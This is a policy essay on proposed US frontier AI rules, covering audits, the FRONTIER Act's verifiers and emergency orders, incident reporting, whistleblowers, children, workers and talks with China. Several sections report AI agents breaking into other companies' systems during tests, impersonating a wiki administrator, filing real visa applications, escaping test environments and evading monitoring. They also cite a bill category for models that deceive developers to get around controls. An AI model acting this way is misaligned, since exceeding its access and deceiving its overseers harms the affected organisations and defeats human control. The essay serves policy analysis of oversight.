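The legal basis was doubtful. Just Security pointed out that the administration's June executive order could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system, because it invoked no statute that allowed one. Lutnick relied on export-control law instead, but a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites observed that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23.

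The Brennan Center (2026) suggested on June 16 that the "chaotic" ban might be an early sign of how the administration would regulate AI. OpenAI released a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 ten days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

Some read these events as a warning against government control over releases. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models, so the June order could have been retaliation. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a possible abuse of such power in which the White House secretly gives one party's national committee early access to new models before an election and denies it to the other. In the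 October 20 post, Londoño called guardrails on the government "equally as urgent" as guardrails on the companies. Anyone who sees the June order as retaliation would expect officials to use an audit rule as another means of pressure.

Others conclude that the country needs published rules. Rasser argues that without a formal process, the government acted on one technology company's unverified claims about another, and calls this the definition of capture. Rasser proposes a statutory review agency with emergency powers and safeguards against capture. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticized an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed it on a failure to prepare and hire experts.

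Officials remained secretive when they finished their testing framework on August 3, though they might defend the secrecy of June as the result of an emergency. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that they withheld even the metrics and the starting date. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

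The evidence supports both readings, and they point to much the same remedy. Published criteria would have made it harder for the government to act on a vague concern, and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic an alternative to private talks. But Cantwell's audit rule would not have been enough, because her outline does not restrict the government's other powers. Fable 5 could have passed an audit in May and still fallen under export controls in June. Brookings recommends holding export-control decisions to the same standards as other AI regulation. Londoño's call for limits on the government addresses a real gap in Cantwell's plan.

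The events of June also show why testing has to continue after release. An auditor could easily have missed the method Amazon's researchers reportedly found. When a released model fails a test, the government needs milder options than a shutdown, such as a deadline for fixing it or limits on one capability.

### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without approval and give the government a defined power to intervene later.

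| | Cantwell's framework | FRONTIER Act | Government practice in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | An independent audit of each covered model | Licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | Private talks and export controls |
| Timing | Before release, with continuous testing | At least every six months | Before or after release |
| Criterion | NIST standards | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | None published |
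| If nobody has reached a decision | The model stays unreleased | The developer may release it | Unclear |
| Time limit on a suspension | Not specified | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None published |
| Appeal | Not specified | Administrative hearing and federal court | No special procedure |

The bill's new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. A developer would have to hire one only if it is "very large," meaning it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The U.S. House text requires the verifier to send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company has 14 days to explain what it will correct, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether those corrections are adequate.

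The verifier would assess the company's safety framework, governance and safeguards, so the company could release a new model between two reports. If new information invalidated a favorable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Cantwell's audit would examine each model before its public release, which is safer if the tests are good but requires many more auditors.

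The bill also allows for the shortage of auditors. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one with available capacity received a license. Since the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the requirement might not take effect until about 18 months after enactment. It could take longer if the office implementing the bill is slow to start. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes how the bill sets up that office.

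The rules on independence are fairly strict. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its license if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct. This immunity may attract more verifiers, but it removes much of their financial reason to be careful, which should trouble libertarians who rely on liability.

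The bill responds to the events of June by providing for emergency orders. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use upon finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

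This is much better than an unexplained letter, but it would not necessarily have ended the June shutdown sooner. Fable 5 was shut down for 18 days, while a provisional order could last 45 days and a final order another 90, for a total of 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. The Secretary, the post Lutnick held in June, would have the power to issue these orders and would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. Officials might also evade the limits by citing a national security concern that falls short of imminent catastrophe. To meet Londoño's demand more fully, Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls on models.

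Emergency orders work best for closed models, because a company cannot recall weights it has already published. Congress could therefore require an audit before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and rely mainly on emergency orders for models that stay on the developer's servers. A closed model could still do serious damage in the hours before an order took effect, but far fewer releases would have to wait for an audit.

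## Disclosure, incident reports and penalties

The government can use an emergency order to stop a dangerous model only if it knows about the danger. Cantwell's third principle, which the Senate Commerce Committee titles "Transparency and Accountability Through Disclosure, Oversight and Consequences", would require developers to disclose risks and safeguards and to report safety incidents, which according to Roll Call include "unsafe recursive self-improvement".

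Roll Call explains that phrase as an AI model developing itself or other models without human instruction. A model that secretly trains a copy of itself clearly qualifies, but many cases would be harder to classify. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to speed up the training of the company's next model, and the agent rewrites the training code and starts three training runs that nobody requested. A lawyer could argue that the engineer's instruction covered the extra runs, and someone would still have to decide whether they were unsafe. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist.

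Cantwell has not chosen the penalties, but the committee aide told Roll Call that they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. Roll Call's account does not mention whistleblower protections or changes to developers' liability, which could both matter as much as the fines.

### Why libertarians prefer disclosure

Cato accepted similar duties in its primer on the Great American AI Act. In objecting to the White House's secret testing framework in August, Londoño also assumed that the public needs information about dangerous models. Cato would therefore probably find most of the third principle easier to accept than the audit rule, at least if the penalties were moderate.

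A disclosure rule leaves the developer free to release a model and the customer free to refuse it. The regulator needs to know only whether the company has published a risk assessment, not whether the model is safe. Mistakes also usually do less harm, because a pointless disclosure rule wastes staff time, while wrongly refusing to approve a model keeps a useful product off the market.

Some developers make a similar case. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic expected that agreeing on safety standards and evaluation methods could take months to years. It proposed interim disclosure duties for the largest developers and deliberately avoided heavily prescriptive rules. A libertarian, however, might want Congress to stop at disclosure.

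Disclosure is least useful to people who never chose the product. If a stray AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, access to the developer's safety plan will not have helped the hospital. Reports to the government are more useful in such cases because officials can warn other possible victims.

### Compelled speech, trade secrets and security

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. A report that a model entered another company's network on a certain date is factual, but a risk assessment is partly opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make online businesses assess how their services might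 expose children to harmful content.

That ruling concerned opinions about harmful speech, so it may not protect a developer from having to assess whether its agents could escape a test system. It is more likely to undermine a rule about what a chatbot might tell users. Keeping the assessments confidential might not solve the problem, since the California businesses had to give theirs only to the state's attorney general, and only on request.

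Publication can also reveal a company's methods to its rivals, or a failed safeguard to attackers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their reports on new models to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each exception is reasonable, but together they could let developers withhold most of what an outsider would want to know.

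Security researchers handle a similar conflict by privately telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing the details later, often after 90 days. Congress could likewise require a prompt confidential report, then a public summary once the developer has fixed the problem.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes confidential quarterly filings on automated AI research, with additional filings when something important changes. This suits recursive self-improvement better than incident reports, because a company could automate its research gradually without any single event that looks like an incident. But customers would learn nothing from confidential filings, and Londoño would have reason to repeat the August complaint about secrecy.

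### Deadlines and penalties in the House bills

The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act cut this to 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois. Engineers may not understand an incident within three days, but the initial report must include only its date, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation.

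By the summary from Trahan's office, an event counts as a critical safety incident in any of these cases:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed for that purpose, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

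Every frontier developer would have to report such incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models that only their own staff use. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. The penalties that Cantwell's aide mentioned would therefore not be unusual for a bipartisan bill.

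Large penalties are hard to justify when the definitions are vague. Suppose a developer with $40 million in annual revenue decides in good faith that a strange event was not a loss of control, and the government disagrees 200 days later. The maximum fine would be $200 million, five times the company's annual revenue. The same fine would be 1% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $20 billion. A court could impose far less, but a small company's lawyers would have to plan for the maximum.

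Advisers would probably tell a developer to report almost everything. A 5% chance of a $200 million fine is an expected penalty of $10 million, while a short report might cost $20,000. Unnecessary reports would do developers little harm, but a small federal office that received many of them might overlook a serious report.

Congress could reduce this problem by starting the daily fine only when the Under Secretary tells a company that an event is reportable, and by reserving the heaviest penalties for deliberate concealment. As a precedent, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days to a program run by NASA. A similar rule would be consistent with Cato's support for punishing companies that lie.

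### The test incidents of 2026

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that without a federal duty to report, companies decide how, when and what to report after their models break out. The incidents made public between July and September 2026 are a fair test of that arrangement.

| Developer | Incident | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation | Hugging Face published an account in July; OpenAI followed five days later |
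| Anthropic | Claude models entered outside systems in four cases during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic disclosed the cases between July 30 and September 9 and published an assessment of the models' behavior |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems during a test | CNN reported the incident in August, and Meta confirmed it |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems during testing | The Indian Express reported the incidents in September, and Google confirmed them |
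| OpenAI | Agents took over an old German-language wiki | The incident became public in early September |

Important details came out later, in August, when *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The wiki incident is the strongest evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seemed to have known about it for many months without disclosing it. The agents had been impersonating one of the wiki's administrators since late May.

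Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the Hugging Face case, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If OpenAI knew about the wiki in early summer, reporting it then might have led other companies to check their own test systems sooner. A company that discloses an incident bears the embarrassment while its competitors share the benefit, so companies will tend to disclose too little. Libertarians who accept market failure as a reason for regulation should take this argument seriously.

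A reporting duty would not have revealed incidents that the companies had missed, and it could even discourage a company from looking for them. Congress would also need to require companies to monitor agents and keep records of what the agents do.

The law would also have to cover the right events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover it as a loss of control, for which the bill requires no proof of harm. It is less clear whether the bill would cover the Anthropic cases, because a lawyer could blame them on the testers, as Londoño did.

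Reporting also does little to explain an incident unless someone investigates it. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but, as GovAI points out, EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive reports but could not demand documents about an incident, so the bill would mainly make disclosure faster and more consistent. Anthropic's voluntary assessment was more detailed than the initial report the bill requires.

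Another disclosure in October made the White House less willing to leave the matter to the companies. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

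The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The administration had arranged the companies' Joint Commitment, but by the time Londoño praised it on October 13, the administration was already asking for more than voluntary disclosure.

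The visa applications would probably not count as a critical safety incident under either House bill, since nothing about them suggests a catastrophe. But the model treated a real website as part of a test, which is close to what happened in Anthropic's more serious cases. Congress could ask companies to report such near misses without attaching penalties.

Cantwell's reporting duty would also apply only to frontier developers. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads between devices. They also note that half of all downloaded AI agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. If such an agent uses an open-source model, any useful report would have to come from whoever runs the agent. Requiring those reports would extend the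 law to far more businesses and raise Cato's concern about compliance costs again.

### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

A fine for hiding an incident deters a company only if someone might reveal the incident, and employees are often the only people who can. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit reports confidentially, but unlike the June draft, it does not protect employees who submit them. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has introduced a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with cosponsors from both parties. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in the AI industry, considers it the first federal legislation specifically to protect insiders who raise safety concerns. AIWI also favors protecting employees who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

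Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect employees who report illegal conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* explains that these laws can miss AI dangers that are not yet illegal. Cantwell's reporting duty would partly close that gap, because an employee who revealed a hidden incident would then be reporting a violation. The objection libertarians might raise, that employees should be free to sign confidentiality agreements, is weak when an agreement conceals a danger to people who never signed it.

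Lawsuits are another way to hold developers accountable, and they fit Cato's preference for remedies after harm occurs. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day Cantwell's framework was released, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers. In November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that AI companies were facing new lawsuits over loss of control.

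More lawsuits could make voluntary disclosure less informative. A company that publishes a frank account of its mistakes gives plaintiffs evidence, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the account short. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from suits for damages, although courts can still hear the facts its investigators gathered. If Congress treated official reports on AI incidents the same way, companies could speak more openly to investigators, and victims could still use a developer's own records to prove negligence.

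## Partnerships, children, workers and global standards

Fines and lawsuits apply to the companies that build frontier models, while Cantwell's last three principles extend to city governments, children, job applicants and foreign countries. They are also vaguer. Roll Call's account of them includes no dollar amounts, age limits or list of the decisions that would need human oversight.

### Defensive AI and local governments

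A hospital that adopted Cantwell's "defensive AI" might have a model search its software for flaws, confirm each one by attacking a copy of the system, and write a patch. Someone then has to test the patch and install it without interrupting patient care, so the hospital can easily find flaws faster than it fixes them.

Experts already advise state and local governments to treat outages as a "new normal" because people are discovering so many more flaws, according to Quinlan (2026) in *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A power company could therefore suffer an AI-powered attack or a failure of its own AI system, and help against attackers would do little about such a failure.

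Six days after publishing the framework, Cantwell promoted part of it in a letter to the White House, signed with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes the October 13 letter to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House's AI task force, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office. The senators asked for a national response built around "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI". They wanted enough money and expertise for CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. They also wanted the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, supplemented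 by qualified outside testers. Neither request would create a new power to block a model's release, which probably made the letter easier for a Republican to sign.

The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or took "other unexpected actions". The number is alarming but hard to interpret because the last category could include trivial events.

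Cato's scholars have little quarrel with cooperation that a company can refuse. Londoño wrote in the Washington Examiner that keeping a light touch does not require the administration to do nothing, and Huddleston accepts that cybersecurity may need specific attention. Their concern would be what cooperation turns into, and recent history has examples:

- DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Leading AI companies supported it, and the government paid prizes for results. This is cooperation in a fairly pure form.
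- In August 2025 the government converted grants for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. A subsidy had become part ownership.
- The Pentagon's supply chain label for Anthropic is closer to direction, since a company that suffers elsewhere for declining a request has little choice.

A partnership law could guard against the last case by opening the program to any qualified company and forbidding officials to use contracts, audits or export decisions to penalize companies that refuse to take part. These rules would also give Londoño some of the limits on government power that the October 20 post called for.

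Help for local governments should worry libertarians less, since those governments already run the water systems and emergency lines that need protection. Money is the larger problem. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, which is less than $3,000 a year for each of the roughly 90,000 local governments if divided evenly. Shared state teams that install fixes for many towns would probably achieve more than small grants. Grants also come with conditions. If Congress paid only for products that met a NIST standard, the standard would be nearly mandatory for anyone selling to cities, even if it remained officially voluntary.

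### Children's use of AI products

The case for protecting children starts from harm that has already occurred. Thomson Reuters describes teenagers who took their own lives after interacting with chatbots, and people who used AI tools to make fake images that undress women and children. The order of events does not establish that a chatbot caused a particular death, but these cases are much closer to the demonstrated harms Cato asks for than anything on Cantwell's list of catastrophic risks.

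Cato nevertheless prefers to leave most decisions to families. In its review of the White House's March recommendations, it argued that every child and family is unique, and that parents and other trusted adults are better placed than policymakers to help young people use technology well and respond to crises. It also noted that many people want AI to be "moral," but most Americans do not share the same morals. Lawmakers who banned chatbot answers that are "harmful to minors" would have to choose among those morals. Huddleston sees the subject as a continuation of the older debate over young people's safety online.

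The sharpest dispute is over age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age. A service can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a face scan, or rely on a setting a parent chooses on the child's device. The first two methods also burden adults, because a service has to check everyone to identify the children. Cato's reviewer warned that such checks raise privacy and speech concerns for all users, and cited a letter from hundreds of computer scientists as a reason to doubt that the checks can protect privacy.

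Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 1 million of them minors, and its face scan misclassifies 5% of adults as minors and 10% of minors as adults. The service would wrongly restrict 450,000 adults, who would have to show identity documents to get full access, and would give full access to 100,000 minors.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The decision gives only limited support for age checks on a general chatbot, because most of what a chatbot produces is speech that minors also have a right to receive. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the AI blogger thezvi thought the White House had mostly avoided the hard questions of implementation, but called age assurance "the right compromise if done correctly".

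Parental choice works well for deciding whether a 15-year-old should use a chatbot for homework, but parents cannot test at home how the chatbot will respond when that teenager mentions suicide after 200 messages. Developers can, and Congress could require them to run such tests and have a plan for responding to suicidal users, without requiring age checks. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots partly takes this approach. It requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users of any age, while some extra duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors.

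Existing law may also address more harms than supporters of new rules expect. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. Such lawsuits fit Cato's approach, but they help a family only after the harm has occurred.

### Worker training

Cantwell wants federal money for worker training. Huddleston recommends AI literacy and education as a response to job disruption, so the two partly agree on the remedy. But Huddleston's principle does not include federal funding, and a libertarian would probably ask why employers, states or workers should not pay instead.

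Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a bill under which the AI industry would pay for an AI Horizon Fund. The fund would support job training, paid work that carries a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects statements from the bill's supporters. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, calls the source of the money a "Big Tech tax". Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, argues that the bill would protect workers before the disruption arrives, whereas internet policy came years too late.

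It seems fair for companies that profit from replacing workers to help them, but the tax would be hard to target. Nobody can reliably separate the jobs that AI eliminated from those that would have disappeared anyway, and the companies could pass some of the cost on to customers whose jobs AI has made easier. Training also has a mixed record. In a large federal experiment, access to general training funds did little to raise people's earnings within 30 months. Programs that prepared people for particular jobs with local employers did much better in other randomized trials. These programs depend on knowing which jobs employers will need to fill, and rapid progress in AI makes that harder to predict.

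### Human oversight of consequential decisions

A human reviewer is useful only with enough time, information and authority to overrule an AI system. Suppose a company's system ranks 400 job applicants and one employee has an eight-hour day to review the results. That leaves 72 seconds per applicant, so the employee will probably approve nearly everything. A law that only required a person to sign off would make the company pay for a reviewer but change few outcomes. Requiring careful review for every rejected applicant who asks for it would cost less and probably catch more mistakes.

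Cato would probably judge this provision differently for government and private uses of AI. Huddleston wants safeguards on the government's own use of AI to protect civil rights and civil liberties, which is consistent with human review of decisions about policing or public benefits. For private employers and lenders, Cato usually argues that discrimination is already illegal.

The best reply is in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee found that many existing laws may apply to AI but that together they are "patchy and confused". People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, and even when they do, its reasoning is opaque. The committee heard of systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It also criticized developers' freedom to pass liability to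 the businesses that use their products, even though those businesses are often less able to find or prevent problems.

American discrimination law differs from British law, so the committee's findings about gaps do not apply directly to the United States. But a rejected applicant in Ohio who does not know that software made the decision is as unlikely to sue as one in Britain. A duty to tell people when AI played a significant part in a decision would help existing law work, and Cato should find this part of the provision the easiest to accept.

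### Global standards and China

Cantwell's sixth principle addresses the problem that a model developed anywhere can cause harm in America, whether by escaping human control or by helping someone make a pathogen.

Two weeks before publishing the framework, Cantwell joined 16 other senators in asking President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on AI with China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* dates their letter to September 23, the day before a planned summit. The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and technology to verify that each side was keeping its promises. They expected any agreement between the two countries to become a global standard.

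Verification is the hardest item. Each government could estimate the other's large training runs from chip purchases, electricity use and data center inspections, but it could not easily confirm that a company had tested a model honestly or that nobody was running a hidden copy. Presidents Biden and Xi avoided this problem in November 2024 by agreeing only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, with no means of checking. An agreement to exchange tests and report escaped agents would be a modest next step, since each side would benefit from early warning even if it distrusted the other's remaining promises.

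The letter also does not fit well with the phrase "U.S.-led". Allies might adopt NIST's standards, but China would presumably expect an equal part in writing any shared standards.

Cato's record suggests two objections to global standards. Its scholars blame European privacy law for keeping AI products off the market, and a global standard could bring similar rules to the United States. They also insist that Congress should make AI policy, but a president can often commit the country to an international arrangement without a vote in Congress. Congress could meet the second objection by requiring its approval before any such commitment binds American companies.

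The first objection is harder to answer, because a developer could not escape a bad global rule by moving to another country. But a common standard would weaken a frequent argument against domestic regulation, that it lets foreign rivals take the market. If Chinese developers had to run the same tests, an American developer would lose less by running them. American negotiators would also have a stronger case for asking China to accept requirements that American companies already had to meet.

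### One framework or several bills

Combining these subjects with catastrophic risk could bring in more supporters. Gold (2026), in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, describes a group whose top goals include preventing catastrophic risk, protecting people from digital fakes and letting states pass their own laws. The Daily Signal's *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* cites an Institute for Family Studies poll in which 88% of Americans wanted AI tested for national security risks and 87% for risks to children and families. Support for mandatory safety testing was 82% overall and 90% among Trump voters. Most respondents evidently wanted both kinds of testing. But they would not have to pay or do anything for AI to be tested, so the poll is weak evidence of support for age checks or a new tax.

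The additions also bring new opponents, so the votes each one gains and loses have to be counted separately. In a hypothetical example, 57 senators support the frontier rules alone, three short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Adding child protections gains five votes and loses one, for a total of 61. Adding a worker fund paid for by industry then gains two and loses eight, leaving 55. A tax would also cause a procedural problem, because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House.

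Covering children, hiring and other uses of AI in a federal bill would also make preemption harder to negotiate, because states have passed many more laws on these subjects than on frontier models. Companies would want the bill to displace those laws, and many of its new supporters would object. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that activists on both left and right have sought far-reaching state rules, and that Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Fortune (2026) warned in August that the fight over which subjects states may regulate could overshadow the federal framework.

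Cato has a similar difficulty. Londoño wants a "unifying" statute, but Cato's scholars mocked Senator Blackburn's bill for covering everything. They dislike broad bills, yet a narrow federal law would leave most of the patchwork in place.

Other legislators have addressed these subjects in separate bills. *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) describes a set of bills from Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, on biased algorithms, chatbots, workplace surveillance and data centers. The FRONTIER Act covers only frontier models.

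Cantwell should probably divide her framework the same way, as her committee's aide has said she might. Cyber defense and international testing belong with the frontier standards because they need the same experts and much of the same evidence. Worker training and consequential decisions can go into separate bills without weakening the safety rules. Child protections are the best candidate for the main bill because they might attract Republicans and make a veto more awkward. They are also the part most vulnerable to legal challenge, so the bill would need a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if judges strike down one provision.
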